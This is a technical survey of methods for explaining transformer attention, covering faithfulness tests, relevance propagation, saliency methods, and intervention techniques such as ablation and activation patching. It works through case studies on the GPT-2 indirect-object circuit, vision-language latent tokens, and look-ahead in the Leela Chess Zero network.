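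Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether the sign of an explanation's score matches the direction of the input's effect on the model's confidence. They removed the part of the input with the largest score, positive or negative. If the score was positive, confidence in the model's answer should fall, and they counted a rise as a violation. In one case, a model correctly answered that a girl in a photograph was eating a donut, but removing the most attended 10% of image regions raised its confidence in that answer by 0.12.

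The table shows the share of violations for raw attention and for three combinations with the gradient.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × absolute value of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The scores in the last row are all positive, so they cannot correct signs. They must improve on raw attention by ranking a different input as the most important. Both the sign and the size of the gradient therefore contribute to the result.

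In two models that answered questions about images, raw attention had a violation rate of about 40% yet did well on two standard deletion tests. Those tests remove many tokens, which can hide a mistake about the highest-scoring token. Scores based on the lengths of value vectors also had many violations because, like attention weights, they are always positive.

The test somewhat favours gradients, because a gradient estimates how the output would respond to a small change. That estimate may become less reliable in deep networks. Violations increased with the number of layers, and Liu and colleagues report a 14% increase for attention times gradient from simpler attention models to transformers. A related method by Chefer and colleagues, which also multiplies attention by gradients, generally worked best for transformers.

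Relevance propagation is another signed method. It divides the answer's score among the inputs of the last layer, then repeats this layer by layer back to the tokens. At each step, the shares are meant to add up to the original score. Researchers have to choose a rule for dividing the score, and You et al. show that this choice can be arbitrary.

One example is a network that multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, splits the score of a product equally between its two factors. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both networks compute the same function, and setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in either. The shares differ only because the multiplications are grouped differently, so they can't measure the effect of removing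 an input.

You and colleagues then compared AttnLRP with an older version, CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed and sends relevance back only through the value vectors. On film reviews from the SST dataset, the correlation between relevance scores and the effects of deleting single words was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On the longer IMDb reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

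Deleting one word at a time is an imperfect standard, particularly in long texts with repeated evidence. The researchers also removed words cumulatively, starting once from the top of each ranking and once from the bottom. A good ranking should produce a large difference between the two. On IMDb, the difference was 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP, but only 3.14 for the ranking based on single deletions and 1.47 for rollout. Relevance propagation therefore ordered the words better than its modest correlations suggest. These results come only from BERT, and it's uncertain how well they apply to current language models.

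### Different weights can give the same head output

In the 2019 experiments, very different attention maps led to nearly the same prediction. A transformer's attention head can also produce exactly the same output vector from different weights. Suppose three positions have the value vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an output of (1, 1), and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. Later layers cannot respond to the difference because they receive only the output.

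A head's attention weights can change without changing its output whenever a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. In the standard BERT model, each head's value vectors have 64 entries. For a text of 122 tokens, there are at least 57 independent ways to adjust a head's weights slightly while keeping their sum at 1 and the output unchanged.

In 2020, Brunner and colleagues responded by splitting the weights into a part that has no effect on the head's output and a remainder they called effective attention (recounted in Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*). In the example, adding any multiple of (1, 1, −2) to the weights leaves the output unchanged. Removing the component in that direction turns both sets of weights into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

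Effective attention thus removes a distinction that cannot affect the rest of the network. But an effective weight is no longer simply the share of the mixture that comes from a position. In the second case, the network's mixture came entirely from the third position, while effective attention spreads the weight over all three. Effective weights can also be negative. The correction makes attention maps easier to compare, but the largest entry is no better a guide to which token the answer depends on.

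Like the recurrent classifiers, transformers can learn different attention maps for the same task. Lopardo and colleagues describe work by Cui and colleagues on a transformer that counts repeated tokens. It could solve the task with attention weights that depended strongly on the tokens or with weights that hardly depended on them. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues of networks that process nested brackets, in which one layer's attention pattern could be nearly random while accuracy stayed high. A network may therefore be solving a task systematically even when its attention map looks meaningless.

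### A map does not show why the weight is there

An attention weight comes from matching a query with a key. Two heads might both attend from a king to a rook, one because the rook gives check and the other because it is the nearest piece. Their attention maps would look the same in that position.

To find the reason, researchers have to take the score q_i · k_j apart. If the vector at each position is roughly a sum of features, directions that each stand for some recognisable property, the score is also a sum:

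score ≈ sum over features f at i and g at j of (interaction between f and g)

A large term might come from "king in danger" at position i and "piece giving check" at position j. Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) uses this kind of decomposition, with features extracted from a language model's activations. The explanation depends on the quality of those features and leaves out whatever they fail to capture. Because softmax compares scores, a complete explanation of a large weight must also include why the other positions scored lower.

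Relevance propagation can address part of the same question. AttnLRP sends some of the answer's score back through the softmax to the queries and keys. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and assigns the queries and keys no relevance, so it cannot show why a head attended where it did. Yet CP-LRP predicted the effects of deleting words from the SST reviews better than AttnLRP, which aims to explain more of the computation. You et al. suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule is the cause, because it uses a linear approximation that is inaccurate for large changes.

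### The case for saliency methods

If we want to know which words mattered, we could skip attention. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observe that most work on attention as explanation has this aim and is meant for model developers. They recommend input saliency methods, which score each input token by its effect on the output. Some of these methods use gradients, some propagate relevance backwards, and others delete or blank out words.

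"The elephant in the interpretability room" argues that saliency methods, such as gradients, generally take account of the entire path from the input to the answer, whereas an attention weight belongs to one point along it. Convenience is also a poor reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes about one line of code and one additional backward pass. If researchers validate attention by comparing it with gradients, they might as well use the gradients.

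Lopardo and colleagues support this case mathematically for a simplified transformer with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. With a single head, the model's output is the sum of a_t · s_t over the tokens. An attention map shows a_t, the attention weight on token t, but not s_t, the amount that the token's value vector would add at full weight.

Lopardo and colleagues derive what two saliency methods measure instead. LIME replaces random sets of words with a neutral filler and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts, its score for a token in their model with one head is approximately

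1.5 · (a_t · s_t − a'_t · s'_t)

where a'_t and s'_t are the corresponding quantities for the filler at the same position. If the filler contributes nothing, the two positions from the first example score 0.135 and 0.75, which puts them in the right order. If s_t is zero, the token's own term disappears however large its weight is.

One part of the gradient reflects how changing the token would alter what the head copies from it, and the other reflects how the change would alter the token's weight, a_t. Increasing that weight helps the answer only if the token's value favours the answer more than the weighted average of all the values does. Both parts contain a_t as a factor, but the gradient also depends on the value and output layers, so it can be negative even though the weight is positive.

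In one example, seven methods explained how a classifier judged the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". All ranked "questionable" highly, but the two attention scores put "popular" first. Only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input marked any word as counting against a positive judgement.

The mathematics covers only this small model, which has no residual stream and no further nonlinear layers. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could grow in a deeper network. In practice, some saliency methods do badly in deeper networks. Integrated gradients had correlations of −0.05 and 0.00 with single deletions in You and colleagues' tests on BERT, and attention did better than a gradient method in most of Basu and Chakraborty's comparisons. The argument for choosing a method designed to measure the right quantity is sound, but a particular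 saliency method may still fail to measure it.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency has limits and don't endorse a particular method. Deleting words to test their importance leaves unnatural text, and a list of scores for separate words can't show how the words combined. They also think it is legitimate to study what attention heads do, which is a different aim from ranking words.

### Better rankings and causal use

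The best-supported corrections for ranking inputs are gradient-weighted attention and relevance propagation, which both account for what a head copies and whether it helps or harms the answer. Using the lengths of value vectors takes less computation and improves the ranking mainly by preventing sinks and separators from dominating it. Rollout helped in a small network but has done poorly in larger ones. Effective attention and the decomposition of attention scores serve other purposes and are of little use for ranking inputs.

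Even an accurate ranking would not show that the model used a particular internal state. Most of these scores come from a single run of the model, plus at most a backward pass, and rest on assumptions about what a change would do. Suppose that two words each supply evidence worth 3, and a later layer caps the total at 3. A small change to either word has no effect, so the gradient gives both a score of 0. A relevance rule that preserves the total and treats the words alike gives each 1.5. Removing one word leaves the answer's score at 3, and removing both lowers it to 0. Neither set of scores shows this pattern, so someone would have to remove the words to find it.

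Saliency methods that delete words change only the input. They can show that the answer depends on "rook", but not that it depends on what a particular head copied from that position. The information may have reached the output through another head, or the model may have used the word for something else. To find out whether the head's contribution mattered, researchers have to change that contribution while leaving the input unchanged.

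## How can an attention map be tested by intervention?

An attention map can suggest what a head does, and an intervention can test whether the model's answer depends on it. Suppose a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and continues with "Mary". In one head's map, the row for the last word puts most of its weight on "Mary", which suggests that the head copies the name to the output. Researchers test this by intervening on the head itself, roughly as follows:

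1. State the hypothesis in full, including what the head copies and whether this raises or lowers the answer's score. The map shows neither.
2. Predict what an intervention should change if the hypothesis is true, and what it should leave alone. Disabling this head should make "Mary" less likely relative to "John", but the model should still expect a name.
3. Intervene and measure the change in the output.
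4. Make a control intervention of the same size, for example on another head, or by moving the same amount of attention to random positions.
5. Repeat the test on inputs that played no part in forming the hypothesis.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for several results that agree. Ablating a component should destroy the behaviour, restoring the component should bring the behaviour back, and the effect should carry over to new examples. It also recommends control interventions on unrelated states, because disturbing a network almost anywhere can change its output.

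### Ways to intervene on a head

The table lists the main interventions on an attention head and the question that each one answers.

| Intervention | What researchers do | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Set the head's output to zero | Does the model need anything that this head adds? |
| Mean ablation | Replace the output with its average over many inputs | Does the model need the part of the output that varies between inputs? |
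| Resampling ablation | Replace the output with the head's output on another input | Does the answer change when the head supplies information from a different text? |
| Blocking an entry | Remove one attention weight, a_ij | Does the model need what this head copies from position j to position i? |
| Patching, corrupted into clean | Insert an activation from a run with a different answer | Is the original activation necessary for the answer? |
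| Patching, clean into corrupted | Insert the original activation into the other run | Is the activation sufficient to restore the answer? |
| Path patching | Change only what one component passes to another | Does the effect travel by this route? |
| Pattern transplant | Replace the attention weights but keep the value vectors | Does it matter how the head distributes its attention? |

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace zero ablation of heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little. Replacing a head's output with zero is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. Suppose a head always adds between 4 and 6 to one entry of the residual stream, depending on the name it copies, and later layers work properly only if they receive about 5. Zero ablation removes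 both the information about the name and the value that later layers need. Mean ablation replaces the output with 5, which removes only the information. *reward-lens* (2026) points out that zero ablation inherently puts the network in a state outside its normal range. The mean may also be a value that the head never produces. Resampling avoids this by using a real output of the head, but it supplies false information instead of none.

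Ablating a head removes everything it copies, but researchers can also remove a single connection by blocking one entry in the head's attention map. One way is to set the entry's score to minus infinity before the softmax. Blocking the largest of the worked example's weights (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09) this way leaves 0.73 and 0.27, so the head copies more from the other two positions. Another way is to set the weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves 0.24 and 0.09, and the head then usually writes a smaller vector. Either side effect could change the answer, so a good control blocks an entry of similar weight elsewhere. A study of a chess network later used this intervention to test a single entry.

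Activation patching requires two inputs that differ in a controlled way. The clean input could be the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted one could end with "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses the term "noising" for patching from the corrupted run into the clean one, and "denoising" for the reverse.

Corrupting a component can give a different result from restoring it. Suppose two heads copy "Mary" and either alone is enough. Corrupting one leaves the answer unchanged, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings "Mary" back. If the answer requires both heads, corrupting one is enough to lose it, and restoring only one does not bring it back. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied individual heads in a language model to decide which ones could use a more efficient form of attention.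 They treat a component as dispensable if corrupting it makes a negligible difference. By this rule, two heads that do the same job would each count as dispensable, even though the model needs one of them.

"Sufficient" also means only that restoring the activation brings back the answer in combination with everything the corrupted run still does correctly, such as recognising that the next word should be a name.

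Patching a head's output also changes the input to later heads, so the result does not show which route the effect took to the answer. Path patching isolates one route by holding the other heads at their original outputs. *The Same But Different* (2024) calls it the most widely accepted technique in this field, but notes that on its own it identifies only which heads matter. Researchers need other evidence, including attention maps, to work out what those heads do.

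A pattern transplant tests the attention map most directly. Patching a head's output may change both where the information comes from and what it is. A transplant inserts new weights a'_ij and keeps the original value vectors, so the head writes

sum over j of a'_ij · W_O · v_j

In 2019, Jain and Wallace similarly inserted hand-made attention maps, keeping the hidden states fixed, to see whether the output would stay the same. A transplant can also test whether a particular pattern restores an answer the model no longer gives.

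### Measuring the effect

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token before the final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The usual measure of an intervention is the change in the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one:

logit difference = z_Mary − z_John = ln(p_Mary / p_John)

Here z is a logit and p a probability. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, the logit difference would equal the log odds of "Mary". A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure ignores changes that affect both names equally, so it is useful for finding heads that choose between them. It would also miss an intervention that made the model say "the" instead of either name.

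To compare results across inputs, researchers express the effect of a restoring patch as a share of the gap between the two runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in one run, always calculated as the logit of the clean input's right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If the difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 1.75 after patching, recovery is 0.75. A recovery of 0.4 would raise the difference only to −0.7, so "John" would still have the higher logit. Recovery can also be below 0 or above 1. For a corrupting patch, the corresponding measure is the share of the gap lost, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

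Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, apply the recovery formula to the logit of the right answer alone. The choice of measure can affect which part of a network seems important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched GPT-2 XL during factual recall and found stronger effects at the last token of the subject's name when measuring probability than when measuring logit difference.

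### The indirect-object study of GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 small is a language model released by OpenAI in 2019, and it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The task is to name the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, and the average probability of the right name was 49%.

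Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The figure may be lower because of a stricter criterion, under which the model has to rank "Mary" above every other token, not just above "John".

#### Finding the heads that affect the answer

Wang and colleagues started with path patching, not with the attention maps. They needed corrupted sentences with the same grammar but no determinate answer, so they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". They then tested each head in turn:

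1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the corrupted one, and store all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again. Replace the chosen head's output at the last word with its output from the corrupted run, and hold every other head at its original output.
3. Record what arrives at the component that might receive the head's information, known as the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded value inserted at the receiver. Let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

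At this stage, the receiver was the residual stream after the last layer, so the test measured each head's direct effect on the answer. Only a few heads had a large effect. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) greatly lowered the logit difference.

#### What the maps suggested

These three heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed that the heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to, and called them name mover heads.

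Separate tests checked whether the heads copy the names they attend to. Across 500 sentences, the more weight a head put on a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. In a calculation where each head put all its weight on a single name, that name was among the five tokens the output favoured most in over 95% of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This calculation uses the head's value and output matrices, so it shows what the head writes when it attends to a name, which the attention map does not.

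Path patching also identified two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, whose replacement raised the logit difference. They attend to names in the same way as the name movers, but their output lowers the score of whatever name they attend to. When the researchers reversed the sign of that output, these heads passed the copying test in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. Someone who had only the maps would probably credit all five heads with producing "Mary", although two of them lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its prediction loss when it is wrong.

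#### Why the heads attend to Mary

Wang and colleagues then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They repeated the path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affected the answer through those queries. When they corrupted all four connections at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads normally steer attention away from the person giving the drink.

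These four heads put an average weight of 0.51 on the second "John". They may therefore copy the name "John" and steer the name movers away from it. To test this, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed the name that the outputs carried, and others changed the position they pointed to. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

| Name carried by the patched outputs | Position of the first "John" | Position of "Mary" |
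|---|---|---|
| The giver's name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The receiver's name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With an unrelated name and the right position, the model still clearly preferred "Mary". With the right name and the wrong position, it preferred "John". Wang and colleagues summarise the results as

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · s_pos + 0.99 · s_name

where s_pos is 1 for the right position and −1 for the wrong one, and s_name is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The weight is on the second "John", but the more important information that the heads copy from there is where the first "John" stands.

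Earlier heads had put this information there. Wang and colleagues found four that attend from the second "John" to the first or to the word after it. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the positions had changed, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the later four heads. When the name changed but the positions stayed the same, the drop was less than 8% as large. This is strong evidence that the earlier heads pass on a position rather than a name, something their attention maps could not have shown.

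#### Testing the whole account

Wang and colleagues combined 26 heads into a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a task. To test whether the circuit was sufficient, they applied mean ablation to all the other heads, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. They computed these averages separately for each template, to preserve information about the grammar but remove information about which name had appeared twice. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it reproduced 87% of the effect.

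A high figure of this kind doesn't show that the circuit includes everything the model uses. A smaller circuit that left out the negative heads and some others had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or all had the same role. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, so the account is clearly incomplete. One difficulty was self-repair, in which other heads took over when the researchers removed the name movers.

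If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this with new inputs, adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these cases, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences. To check whether any extra sentence would cause these errors, they added one about John instead, and the error rate was 0.4%.

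The control rules out the extra sentence as the cause, but the result doesn't require this particular circuit. A model that merely favoured the name that occurred less often would probably show the same pattern. The patching experiments are better evidence against simple counting, because they changed the answer by altering a position. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found these difficult sentences without knowing the circuit. They also found that the four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "Mary" in these sentences, which their account doesn't cover.

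The study focused on attention heads and left intact the layers that process each position separately. Ablating all of these layers after the first made the model unable to do the task, so they contribute something the account doesn't explain. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small number of heads with a direct effect on the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. The study is a convincing example of how to test what an attention map means, but it gives little reason to expect the same kinds of head in other models.

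### Transplanted attention in vision-language models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, used a pattern transplant to test a hypothesis about models that answer questions about images. Before answering, these models generate latent tokens, which are vectors that do not correspond to words. Replacing the contents of these tokens with zeros, noise or fixed vectors lowered average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, which is evidence against the explanation that latent tokens improve accuracy by storing visual evidence.

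Another explanation, based on the attention maps, is that the latent tokens may help by making the model attend to the relevant part of the image. In four of the six models studied, attention to the image was much more concentrated while the model generated latent tokens than while it wrote the answer. The difference was largest in layers 25 to 27.

To test this, Guo and colleagues selected questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens and incorrectly without them. They removed the latent tokens and changed only the attention from the answer to the image, in the layers where the difference in concentration was largest. The total attention on the image stayed the same. They tried three ways of distributing it:

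- the transplant used the distribution that the model had produced while generating latent tokens;
- the random control was just as concentrated, but on randomly chosen places;
- the oracle put the attention on the part of the image that contained the answer.

The table shows how many of the selected questions the models then answered correctly. MVH is the researchers' own training method, and ILVR is an earlier one.

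| Model | Transplant | Random control | Oracle | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, supervised training | 47% | 42% | 60% | 45 |
| MVH, after reinforcement learning | 39% | 33% | 56% | 18 |
| ILVR, first training stage | 36% | 33% | 49% | 78 |

The models' attention gave a recovery of 36% to 47%, but equally concentrated attention on random places did almost as well. The differences were 3 to 6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero for every model. Without this control, the recovery would have looked like good evidence that the models had attended to the right places.

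The recovery rates are also less impressive than they look. The baseline is zero only because the test used multiple-choice questions that the models had all answered incorrectly without latent tokens, so any disturbance that changed some answers would produce some correct ones. Guo and colleagues put the chance rate at 25% in other tests on these questions.

The experiment still shows that changing the attention weights changes the answers. The samples are too small to show that the model's own choice of where to attend is useless. For the model with 18 questions, the interval ran from −11 to +23 points. The oracle result limits how much the hypothesis could explain, even if it were right. With attention directed at the relevant part of the image, the models recovered only 49% to 60% of the cases, so the latent tokens must also help in some other way, or in layers that the intervention did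 not change.

### Sparse and diffuse attention in a small transformer

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested a simpler hypothesis, that a layer with sharply focused attention contributes more to the model's predictions than one with diffuse attention. They trained 45 two-layer transformers, each with one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. The input was groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stood for a cause with two possible values, and the other two stood for effects that usually matched it. After seeing one or two symbols, the model had to predict the next, which sometimes meant inferring the cause from its effects.

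In every model, one attention layer was sparse, with most of its weight on a few positions. The other was diffuse, with weights closer to uniform. The sparse layer came first in 31 models and second in 14. To find out which layer mattered, Mohammadpour and Franke ran each model on pairs of sequences whose last symbols had different implications for the next one. They copied a layer's attention output at the last symbol from one run, the donor, into the other, the base. Because the prediction covers many symbols, they measured recovery over the full list of logits:

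R = (patched − base) · (donor − base) / ((donor − base) · (donor − base))

Each term is now a list of logits, and the dots between brackets are dot products. If each list held a single number, this would be the recovery formula given earlier, with the base run as the corrupted run.

Patching the sparse layer recovered a large share of the difference between the runs, and patching the diffuse layer recovered almost nothing. Patching both recovered no more than patching the sparse layer alone, so the diffuse layer added nothing on this measure, even in combination with the sparse one. The result was the same whether the sparse layer came first or second, so it wasn't merely an effect of the layer's place in the network.

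The rule that sparse layers matter more may not hold in larger models, because attention sinks also produce sharply focused maps, often in heads that add very little. Even in these small networks, attention was only one of the routes. Patching only what the residual stream carries around the attention layer recovered 0.469 of the difference, and attention maps don't show this route.

The sparse layer's attention map identified the right layer, but it couldn't show what the model had inferred. The attention weights depended on the positions of the symbols, not on which symbols they were, so two inputs that led to opposite predictions could have the same map and differ in their value vectors.

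## What did interventions show in a chess network?

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program explores many continuations before choosing a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network, without the search, looks ahead by computing future moves to choose the present one.

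The network might instead rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that use only the current board. For instance, a knight move that attacks two pieces at once is often good, and a network could learn to play such moves by recognising the pattern, without working out what follows. Leela's training leaves both possibilities open. The network learned to predict the results of searches that an earlier version had run. It could do this by computing some of the same continuations, or by recognising the kinds of board on which the search had preferred a certain move.

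### The network and the puzzles

The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, 15 layers and 24 attention heads in each layer. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and every square can attend to every other. Each head therefore produces 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights for a board, and all 360 heads together produce about 1.5 million. The network scores a move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might also store future moves on the squares they involve.

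Jenner and colleagues tested the guess on puzzles from the chess website Lichess. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black can only capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. To remove easy puzzles, they used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the player's moves in the best line a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

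Jenner and colleagues restricted the study to puzzles that Leela solves. A puzzle has one right line but many wrong ones, so they would not know which future moves to look for when Leela fails. The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering.

### What playing strength can establish

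A bot that used only a Leela policy network, the part that chooses moves, reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, far better than most amateurs. Its network was slightly smaller than the one in the study. When Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran the study's network on Lichess, its rating was between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit. They added randomness to its first five moves to vary the openings, which may have lowered its rating.

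Neither rating is strong evidence of how the network chooses its moves, because a large enough collection of heuristics might also play at this level. The puzzles are better behavioural evidence, since the weak network's heuristics fail on them. But Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as the weak network and could hold many more heuristics.

### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching needs a second board for each puzzle, similar to the first but with a different best move. If the boards differed in many ways, patching almost any square would change the output. Jenner and colleagues therefore wanted a small change that spoils the winning move for a reason that simple heuristics would mostly miss. They again used the weak network to find it:

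1. Generate a few hundred variants of the board, each with one pawn added or removed, or one other piece moved to an empty square.
2. Keep the variants in which Leela gives the original winning move less than 10%.
3. Discard those in which the weak network's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2. In these, the reason is often obvious, such as a new pawn that attacks the landing square.
4. Discard those that greatly improve the player's prospects, because some other move may simply have become very good.
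5. Of the rest, choose the variant that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at example boards and did not adjust them based on the intervention results. This makes it less likely that they selected boards to fit the hypothesis.

The researchers then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activation at one square, in one layer, with the activation from the altered board. In early layers, the replacement had the largest effect at the square where the boards differed. In late layers, it had the largest effect at the square the first move lands on, which the network uses directly to score that move. Neither result is surprising, and a network that relied only on heuristics would produce both.

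The middle layers are more informative. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect on each board among the 61 squares other than these three. Those maxima averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

This shows that Leela's choice depends on something stored at the square where the third move lands. That may not be the move itself, because the altered board may also have changed other information about h4, such as which pieces defend it.

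Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where that square differs from the first move's landing square. Jenner and colleagues do not know why. The reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or the first move may look just as good when the opponent's best reply is suppressed.

### One attention weight out of 4,096

The important information is at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late ones, so some part of the network must move it from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, and patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

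Its attention map only then suggested that the head copies information about the third move to the place where the network scores the first move. The weight in the row for the first move's landing square and the column for the third move's is often large, and in 29.8% of puzzles it is the largest of the map's 4,096 weights. This would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles if every weight were equally likely to be the largest.

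To test this, Jenner and colleagues set that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect, which rules out the explanation that any damage to this head would have done the same.

The result is strong for a minority of puzzles. In most puzzles, removing the weight caused a fall of less than 1.5, and even a fall of 1.5 does not necessarily change the move Leela plays.

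The comparison also reverses in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In these puzzles, removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the single one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have another function there.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most in three-move puzzles where the first two moves share a square and the third lands elsewhere. When all three squares differed, or when only the second and third moves shared one, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, was more important in five-move lines that do not. A large weight in L12H12's attention map is therefore a good clue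 to the network's reasoning in only some puzzles.

The location of important heads can change even within one network. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating, and found that the important heads are deeper on average when the rating is set higher.

### Heads that follow the moves of the pieces

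To evaluate a rook move to h4, Leela has to compute what the rook could do from there. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention maps for heads that could help with this, and found 22 that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves.

The maps alone give little reason to connect these heads with future moves, since a network also needs to represent what its rooks attack now. Jenner and colleagues therefore tested the heads in puzzles whose best line continues after the third move. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from copying any information out of the square where the rook would land. They left only the connection back to the square the rook would leave, so that the network could still represent the move itself but not its consequences.

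Blocking that square in the rook heads lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the same square in heads for other pieces, or a random square in the rook heads, had little effect. The effect therefore depended on both the piece and the square, as the hypothesis predicts.

The effect is more common than the one from removing a single weight in L12H12, but this intervention removes many more weights. It is unclear which of the heads matter, and they probably have simpler uses as well.

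### Reading the third move from the activations

The interventions show that the network uses information at the third move's landing square. To find out whether its activations identify the move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe. Its form copies the way an attention head matches a query with a key. Given the first move's landing square t₁, the probe assigns each square y a probability of being the third move's landing square:

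P(y) = softmax over y of ((U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c)

Here h_y is the activation vector at square y, and U, V and c are the probe's learned parameters. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece moves from.

On puzzles outside its training set, the probe's accuracy at predicting the third move's landing square peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe could not have computed most of the answers by itself.

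The probe could reach high accuracy only because of how Jenner and colleagues had chosen the puzzles. If the opponent had several good replies, the third move would depend on the reply, and no probe could predict it reliably from the starting board. The accuracy therefore doesn't show how often Leela represents a future move in ordinary games.

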